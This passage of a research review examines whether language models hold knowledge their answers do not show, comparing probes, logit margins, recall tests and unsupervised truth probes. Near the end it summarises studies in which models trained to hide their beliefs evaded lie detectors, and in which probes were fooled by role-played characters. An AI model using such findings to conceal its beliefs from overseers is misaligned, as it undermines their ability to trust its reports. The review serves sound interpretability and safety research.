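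Concealment is different because the valid and invalid conclusions have the same margins. Every threshold therefore gives 50% accuracy. A threshold of 4.5, for example, would accept one valid and one invalid conclusion. The AUC is also 0.5, since ties count as half. The hidden states still separate valid from invalid conclusions perfectly, but the final step that turns those states into scores for YES and NO does not use the difference.

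In the case of absence, a linear probe does no better than the margin, so it recovers nothing extra. A more complex classifier might still find something, or the model might work out the answer if it could reason in writing first.

Real models can fall between these cases. For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin's AUC was 0.387 above chance and the probe's was 0.464 above chance. By this rough measure, about five sixths of what the probe detected had reached the output, and the rest was concealed. Measuring the hidden states directly gave a similar estimate. Valid and invalid conclusions were 75% as far apart along the direction the model uses to compute the margin as along the probe's direction.

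### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is the main problem, moving it should correct most of the errors that can be corrected from the output. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The new threshold was about 2.93, so the model should answer YES only when it gives YES a probability of at least 95% relative to NO.

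They could also do this without labels. Half of the conclusions were valid, so they set the threshold at the median margin to make half of the answers YES. Accuracy was again 81.0%. *RBCorr* (2026) uses a related correction for questions with two, three or four options. It adjusts the options' log-probabilities on the principle that they should be equal on average when each option is correct equally often. The median method also requires knowing how often YES is correct, and users of a model often don't know this.

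Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold, raising accuracy to 81.4%. With the examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, while its AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore taught the model little about telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. They mostly stopped it from always answering YES, although they also changed how some trials ranked by margin.

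Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering worked better, reaching 90.2% accuracy. This is higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, and about the same as the 89.8% that the probe reached on the hidden states. The experiment does not show whether the model used its written reasoning to extract the remaining information in those states or solved the problems again with more computation.

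Qwen3-0.6B answered YES nearly every time even before it was trained to be an agreeable assistant, and its margins already averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the threshold. This suggests that the training does not cause the excess of YES answers.

### Other prompts and other tasks

To check whether the threshold explains more than one small model's response to one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was close to chance when that distance exceeded about two standard deviations.

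Some relation of this kind is inevitable, because the sign of the margin determines the answer. But changing the prompt could also have changed how well the margin ranked the conclusions, and it affected that ranking much less than it affected accuracy. When the researchers fitted a separate threshold for each prompt, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2.

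The correction has to be made again for each prompt. A threshold taken from one phrasing and applied to another gave 77% to 83% accuracy when the two had similar offsets, but only 63% to 75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations. Estimating the offset from meaningless placeholder text, an established method for multiple-choice questions, gave 55.9% accuracy.

The threshold account failed in another 30 combinations, where the answers were arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions, since reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.97. But the model had connected the symbols with the wrong meanings, and changing the threshold would not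 reverse the ranking.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports reversed rankings even when the answers are not arbitrary symbols. Laubrock asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Converted to AUC, where chance is 0.5, the output of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored about 0.28 on chat messages, and that of Qwen3-8B scored about 0.24 on newspaper articles. Probes typically reached about 0.83 and 0.97 on the same two sets. Laubrock points out that a bad threshold shifts every text's score equally, so it cannot push the ranking below chance.

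It is less clear that these models knew whether a human or an AI had written the texts. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information was easy to find in the texts. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on newspaper articles also tended to rank the chat messages in the wrong order, because features that suggest an AI author in one kind of text can suggest a human author in another. A model that judged both kinds of text by the same fixed features would make the same mistake.

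Laubrock's second test avoids this problem by using statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", whose truth does not depend on style. Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but the output of several base models ranked them poorly. Further training largely corrected this. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, those base models are closer to concealment than to miscalibration.

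Villuri and colleagues also ran a test in which the candidate answer alone did not reveal whether it was correct. The model read a list of moves that an ant makes on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and judged whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path. A probe given only the candidate position had an AUC of exactly 0.500, so any signal had to come from following the moves. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES.

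| Qwen3-0.6B | AUC of margin | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Grid, 2 or 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Grid, 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, neither the margin nor the probe showed much knowledge, as one would expect if the model could not follow the moves. This makes it less likely that the probe indicates knowledge regardless of whether the model has it.

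The threshold account explains the results on shorter paths less well. The probe's AUC was 0.204 above chance and the margin's was only 0.087 above, so less than half of what the probe found had reached the output. The slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B had a margin AUC of 0.799 on the grid task, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. The threshold's share of the gap therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

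Villuri and colleagues used only synthetic tasks in English, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. They did not test whether the same pattern holds for natural questions with less certain labels. They moved the threshold by recalculating answers from the logits, without changing anything inside the model. They restricted their main tests to YES and NO answers because they found that visible features of a written answer could predict its correctness as well as a probe could.

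### Right answers further down the list

A model answering freely chooses among thousands of tokens, and the right one may rank high without coming first. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k most probable tokens. In one of its examples, a model named Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gave a high score to Olympia, the correct answer.

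For LLaMA3-8B and a set of questions based on Wikipedia, they report that Hits@k rises from 17.2% with one token to 57.9% with five. Their detailed results for five tokens are lower, ranging from 36.9% for obscure subjects to 48.3% for popular ones, but the rise is large either way. With 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, the figure for popular subjects is 90.5%.

These figures probably overstate what the model knows. A token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Olympic" would count for "Olympia". With 100 tokens, some will match by chance, and Tao and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Hits@k also gives full credit when wrong answers rank above the right one. If Olympia ranks third, the output narrows the choice to a few candidates but does not identify the right one.

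In another experiment, closer to moving a threshold, the researchers used a prompt that allowed models to answer "unsure". The right answer sometimes ranked just below that word, so they blocked "unsure" and other empty responses and had the model continue from the best remaining token. On popular Wikipedia subjects, LLaMA3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, while the other eight models gained between 0.2 and 7.5 percentage points. Some of the new answers may have been lucky guesses, and the gains are much smaller than the rise in Hits@k. The models do lose some right answers this way, but a general bias against answering accounts for only a small part of their errors here.

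### Why a threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*

Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge with K, the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. Suppose a model is too ready to accept answers, so that it adds a constant c to every score s. Then

s(correct) + c > s(incorrect) + c exactly when s(correct) > s(incorrect)

Every comparison has the same result as before, so K does not change, and correcting the threshold cannot close a gap in K.

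When Gemma 2 9B verified each answer to the Volvo question, for example, it gave "BMW" a score of 0.941 and "Volvo" 0.926. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both answers and one of 0.95 rejects both, but no threshold accepts only "Volvo", because "BMW", the wrong answer, scored higher. The probe, however, ranked "Volvo" first.

Adding a different constant to each question's scores also leaves K unchanged, but it can change an AUC that pools all questions. Suppose the correct and incorrect answers score 5 and 4 on one question, and 2 and 1 on another. K is 1 for both questions, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the correct answer to the second question (2) scores lower than the incorrect answer to the first (4).

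This could affect Villuri and colleagues' results, because they pooled all 1,200 trials. If Qwen3-0.6B leans towards YES more strongly on some topics than on others, its margin could rank the two conclusions of each argument correctly and still have a lower AUC across the pooled trials. A probe might learn to correct for the topic, in which case some of the apparent concealment in their logic test could also come from offsets.

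An offset can change K only if it differs between answers to the same question, as it would if a model favoured short answers or names it has seen often. Gekhman and colleagues' length-adjusted score removes part of the preference for short answers, but the gap remained. A threshold also cannot explain why the probe ranked first some answers that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. In these cases, the output probabilities ranked the answers in the wrong order, which is closer to concealment than to miscalibration.

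### What training on labels adds

Another defence of the view that the knowledge reaches the output is that Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers but did not train any of their three output scores. The probe therefore had both access to the hidden states and training on the task, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. A classifier trained on output probabilities would still count as an external score under their definition, so the probe would have to beat it to show hidden knowledge.

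Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, show how much such training can help. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using only output probabilities. For each token in the answer, the network received the 1,000 highest probabilities, along with the probability and rank of the token that the model had produced. These are the AUCs for versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

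| | Asking the model to verify | Best untrained score | Trained on output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Mistral, film reviews | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, film roles | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Llama, trivia | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama, film reviews | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Llama, film roles | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The trained network did better in every case, so untrained scores can greatly underestimate what the output contains. The improvement over the best untrained score was largest for judging whether a film review is positive. The questions most like those in *Inside-Out* ask which actor played a role, and on these the improvement was only 0.06 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama. These AUCs also pool answers to different questions, so the network could have learned which questions are hard. The results do not show that training would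 raise K.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL the same kind of training by fine-tuning it on questions paired with correct answers. Compared with a probe on the original model, the fine-tuned model was 6.9% more accurate on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on the true-or-false claims, but 1.7% less accurate on the yes-or-no questions. These results only partly support the objection, because fine-tuning can change what a model represents as well as how it answers.

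A little training can also be enough to estimate confidence from a model's output. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares probes with output-based confidence scores before and after Platt scaling. This method uses labelled examples to fit a slope and an offset to each score. Before scaling, the probes matched or beat the output scores. After scaling, the best output score had a mean squared error of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for the linear probe.

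Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the order of the answers unchanged, however, so like a new threshold it cannot affect K. A trained score could raise K only by combining several output probabilities in a way that reorders the answers. For example, Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same verification score, so training on that score alone could not separate them. Separating them would require other information from the output, such as the probabilities of individual tokens or the model's replies to other prompts. *Inside-Out* includes no such trained score, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the probe's lead comes from the hidden states and how much from the labels.

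## The case that stored facts cannot be recalled without the right cue

Probes need a model's hidden states, and logit margins need its output probabilities. Calderon and colleagues use only written answers, so they can also test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both near the frontier at the time. They conclude that these models have stored nearly all the facts in a large set drawn from Wikipedia, and that most of their remaining errors come from failing to recall facts they have stored.

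### Encoded facts and known facts

In this study, a fact links two things in the order in which a source text mentions them. If the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues collect eight responses to each question at temperature 1 and compute its grade:

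g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

Vague and evasive responses don't count. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. Two definitions build on this:

- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes *any* of two tests that resemble its training text. One gives it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear and asks it to continue. The other gives it the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence.
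- A model **knows** a fact if it passes *all* of four questions without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question close to the source's wording and one in everyday language.

Models take the encoding tests without writing out any reasoning before the answer, because reasoning might let them work out a fact they had not stored. They answer the four questions both with and without written reasoning.

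The results place each fact in one of five profiles. A model could do any of the following with the Oasis fact:

| Profile | Passes an encoding test | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct recall** | yes | yes | not needed |
| **Recall with thinking** | yes | no | yes |
| **Recall failure** | yes | no | no |
| **Inference without encoding** | no | no | yes |
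| **Encoding failure** | no | no | no |

With direct recall, the model names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, and Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk. With recall with thinking, it names the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk, but gets it right after writing about Manchester bands of the early 1990s. In a recall failure, thinking doesn't help, although the model still completes the Wikipedia passage correctly.

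A model that cannot complete the passage may still work out the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. This is inference without encoding, and the answer may be only a good guess. In an encoding failure, the model can't produce the fact either by completing the passage or by thinking.

### What frontier models store and recall

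The test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and a search-based check removed those with more than one possible answer. Reverse questions often needed extra detail. For example, many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them also names its director. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it failed a check.

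They tested 13 models with and without thinking. Each fact came with ten tasks, including multiple-choice versions of the four questions, which makes about 4.5 million responses in total. These are the profiles for five of the models:

| Percentage of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 43.5 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 10.3 | 20.3 |
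| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 14.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts in the test set, and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts in the test set despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Of all the facts that Gemini 3 Pro still got wrong with thinking, 87% were encoded but not recalled.

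The encoding figures don't show how much these models know in general, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models had probably seen, from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text. A model might also guess the end of a passage without having stored the fact. They tried to prevent this by rejecting easy completions, such as the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages did not make the answers obvious, but a stronger model could still make better guesses.

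### A gap built into the definitions

Part of the gap arises because a model has to pass any one test to encode a fact but all the tests to know it. Suppose every test is equally hard and a model passes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, a gap of 33 points, even though the passage did not make any fact easier to recall. In practice, a model that answers one question about a fact correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, which makes this effect smaller.

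Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a lower standard for storing a fact than for knowing it. They argue that reproducing a fact once shows that a model has stored it, but that a model that knows the fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. Both definitions are reasonable, but the difference between them reflects more than access.

Their results by question type allow a rough correction. Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Counting only the direct questions would reduce the share of encoded facts that it failed to recall from about 35% to 17%, so about half of the gap depends on also requiring the reverse questions.

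The main findings also held in several other checks. Raising the threshold for passing from 0.5 to 0.99 left encoding close to its maximum in frontier models and made recall failures a larger share of the errors. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the main one on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. None of 104 comparisons between the source's wording and everyday wording showed a statistically significant difference in the overall pass rate. However, a model can pass equally often with both wordings but fail on different facts, and requiring it to pass with both would then lower the share of facts counted as known. None of these checks applied the same rule to encoding and knowledge.

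### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

Multiplying these figures gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and directly recalled, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones, a difference of 24 points. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the difference would still have been 21 points. A lack of capacity to store rare facts, which is how researchers have usually explained errors on them, therefore accounts for little of the difference in this model. The other frontier models showed the same pattern, but smaller models, such as Gemma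 3 4B, also encoded far fewer of the rare facts.

Page views measure how many people read about a subject, not how often it appears in training data. The researchers expect a more direct measure to show an even stronger pattern.

### Reverse questions

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot give it in the other, a problem known as the reversal curse. Among encoded facts, all but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. But when the models chose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and that the only failure is in recalling it. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded and when they compared answers of the same type, such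 as people or places.

Multiple choice is weak evidence for this, because a model can also succeed by eliminating wrong options. One of the paper's examples asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question rules out Friends Again, which leaves three. If reverse questions rule out options more often than forward ones, they would seem easier in multiple choice even if the model had not learned the reverse link.

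Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, measured how often models could pick an answer by ruling out the others. They asked models to choose the word that matched a definition, but replaced the right word with a wrong one that partly fitted. The models chose this replacement in 28% to 41% of cases. With the right word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the replacement. Recognition therefore involves more than elimination, but recognition tests can overstate what a model has stored.

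### A first letter or a first token

If a model has stored a fact but cannot easily recall it, a small cue should let the model produce it. Xia and colleagues tested this on words that a model had failed to name from a definition in 21 attempts. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without input from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. When told that the word begins with "u", it gave the correct answer, "unilateralism", in 20 of 20 samples.

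Across six models, giving the first letter in English recovered 61.6% of the missing words, compared with 11.2% for another 20 attempts without a cue. A wrong letter recovered only 4.8%. But Xia and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out another explanation, that a model could search the words it knows for one that fits both the letter and the definition. The same kind of cue recovered only 2.0% of 300 items that were not about naming words, so the result may not apply to facts like those in WikiProfile.

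In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models a larger cue for factual questions, the first token of the correct answer. They tested 16 open models on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Depending on the model, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random token lowered accuracy.

The first token of an answer can help a model guess the rest, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris from a "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one of the same type, such as the "L" of London, to which the model had given about the same probability. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. The four models they tested continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67%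 of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that the models held some information beyond the cue, but also that the cue itself probably explains a good part of the corrections.

Recognizing a correct start did not help the models find one. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one.

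### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking needs no cue from outside. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model had not known directly, but at most about 20% of the facts that it had not encoded. The WikiProfile questions need no chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help at all. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

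- **More varied answers.** Thinking might produce more different answers, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It would not make the model right consistently. In the models trained to think, consistency improved as well, which counts against this explanation. In Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step, consistency fell.
- **Inference.** The model might work out the answer from other facts. That should also help with facts it has not encoded, where the gains were much smaller. A model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need, however, so this evidence is not decisive.
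- **Easier recall.** Thinking might help the model reach a fact that it has stored. The researchers favour this explanation because it fits both results and the simplicity of the questions.

They also report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. But without thinking, the model had missed more of the rare facts it encoded. Thinking recovered about 55% of those missed rare facts and 73% of the missed popular ones, so rare facts remained harder to recall.

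Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how thinking makes recall easier. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions, one of them with the same four kinds of question as *Inside-Out*. With thinking on, a model was more likely to answer correctly at least once, even when it had 100 attempts. Thinking did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning than on simple ones.

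Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered as well as the switch to thinking mode. On the first set, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and it didn't help as much as real thinking at any length.

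The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra, the correct answer. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking switched off. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

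On both question sets, lists of facts taken from the model's reasoning helped much more than filler. The researchers had removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but other mentions of the answer remained and could have served as hints. When they removed every mention, the benefit was smaller but still considerable. A list of nine kings resembles the passages in WikiProfile's encoding tests, so a model that reasons before answering may be generating context similar to its training text.

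This context can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. They found that 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

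### Training a model to recall

Training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that rewarding correct answers can improve this reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, gave similar rewards to models that answered without reasoning first, and kept the facts in the test questions out of the training data. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46%.

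The models could not have learned the test facts from this training, which suggests that they already held information about those facts. Before training, they could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts. Some of those early successes may have been lucky guesses, but guessing cannot easily explain why the trained models gave the right answers by greedy decoding. Training did not reliably help on SimpleQA, a harder set of questions that the models had rarely answered correctly before.

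### What this means for probes

Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be encoded facts that the right prompt would bring out. This fits part of the evidence in *Inside-Out*. The probe scored proposed answers, so the model's input already contained the words "Volvo Buses", a much stronger cue than a first letter. A model may recognize an answer in this form even if it never produces it in 1,000 attempts.

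But verification gave the models the same cue, and the probe still ranked the answers better. A lack of cues cannot explain that difference, although the probe's training on labelled answers might. This view also does not explain the gaps in comparing numbers or judging logical conclusions, where the prompt contains everything the model needs.

Written answers also cannot show where recall fails, because different failures can produce the same wrong answer. When a model names the wrong band for the Boardwalk, its hidden states may already encode the right one, Oasis, without this affecting the answer. Or the question may never have activated the stored fact, leaving nothing in the hidden states for a probe to find.

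*Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives an example of the second case. When training data described each subject with too little variety, models could memorise the text, but a linear probe could not find the facts in the hidden states for the subject's name. The models could hardly answer questions about the facts either, even after further training to follow instructions. A probe would therefore underestimate what such a model has stored, while a test that reproduces the training context could reveal it.

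Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities in open models by probing the hidden states at the end of a direct question, before any answer or cue appears. Gemma 3 would be suitable, but Calderon and colleagues tested only its behaviour. Outside researchers can show that a closed model such as GPT-5 recalls a fact in one context and not in another, but they cannot show whether its hidden states contained the fact when it answered wrongly.

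## Whether a probe reads knowledge or something that merely accompanies it

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about the right answer, but not that the model itself treats that answer as right. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and is always right. The uncle's tips yield correct forecasts that the uncle himself doesn't believe.

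A probe trained on labels can combine information in ways that the model does not. For example, given enough labelled pairs of numbers, it might learn to compare two sizes that the model represents but does not compare. It might also pick up features of an answer's wording that happen to correlate with correctness. Or it might detect that the model is unsure or has not been trained on the subject, which helps predict an error but does not identify the right answer.

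### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without any labels, so that it could not learn the task from them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to the same question. It works as follows:

- Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−).
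- Run both versions through the model and record the hidden states.
- Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could just detect which word comes last.
- Train a linear probe, which gives each version a probability p of being true, to minimise the average loss over all questions.

The loss for one question is

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

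The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. To answer a question, the method averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and says "yes" if the result is above 0.5. These are the losses for four possible outputs on the question about cats:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss | Average | Answer |
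|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 | undecided |

The loss rewards consistency, not accuracy, so a probe that labels every statement correctly has the same loss as one that labels every statement incorrectly. A trained probe may therefore have "true" and "false" swapped. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

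The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions, and left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of those sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that half of the answers were positive. That correction removes slightly more than half of CCS's lead over the models' own answers. Villuri and colleagues later made much the same correction with the median margin.

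In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with questions that were answered incorrectly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 82.1% on that model without the incorrect answers and 83.8% with them. This suggested that CCS could find a model's knowledge even when the prompt encouraged false answers.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

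CCS assumes that few features of a hidden state are as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. Take, for example, whether the question has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a probe gives p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The loss is then

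[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe has a perfect loss, but it only indicates whether the number of words is even.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. So Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to film reviews and trained probes on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, CCS no longer did better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many runs, it predicted the random word perfectly. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted that opinion.

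In a more realistic test, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. Simpler methods that ignore consistency, such as finding the direction along which the hidden states vary most, generally made predictions similar to those of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Probes trained on labels worked well in all their experiments, so the right answers were still in the hidden states.

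Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simple statements and their negations, using LLaMA 30B. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though they had subtracted each group's average activation.

They also tested classifiers trained on labels, like those of Azaria and Mitchell. These classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements was still 53% to 60%.

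More training data might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that more data cannot remove. Nearly all the statements that people can label are also widely accepted, so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them as one that detects "true". Dropping the labels doesn't help, because for any property P of a statement x,

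Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the same consistency test as "true".

### What later work has answered

These studies used models that are now old, and later work has answered only some of their objections. The failure on negated statements seems to depend on the model and the training data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation. Laubrock's probes identified true statements almost perfectly, including some containing "not". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method meant to protect CCS from prominent distracting features such as "Banana".

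Characters' beliefs are a harder problem, because a model that predicts text well probably represents what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer questions in the role of characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and ran eight existing probes on the 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers both followed the same description of the character, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the role-play itself.

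Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hide what they believed, and used their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Detectors that read hidden states or output probabilities worked on models prompted to lie, but did much worse on the 13 trained models. Another language model that read the trained models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification method favoured beliefs that show up in writing. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

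Lie detection differs somewhat from finding hidden knowledge, because a lie detector must also tell deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes. But both results confirm that a probe can work well on the kind of data researchers usually train on and fail when truth no longer correlates with the features that usually accompany it.

### Features of the written answer

The wording of an answer can be one of the signs that merely accompany knowledge. Villuri and colleagues found this when they asked models to write out logical conclusions instead of judging them. They compared probes on the hidden states with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

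| AUC for predicting whether a written conclusion is correct | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from matching keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Careful labels, strict (Qwen3-4B) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Careful labels, lenient (Qwen3-4B) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Two strong language models produced the careful labels and agreed on at least 99% of answers. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the results. The tested models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which anyone can see without knowing the right answer.

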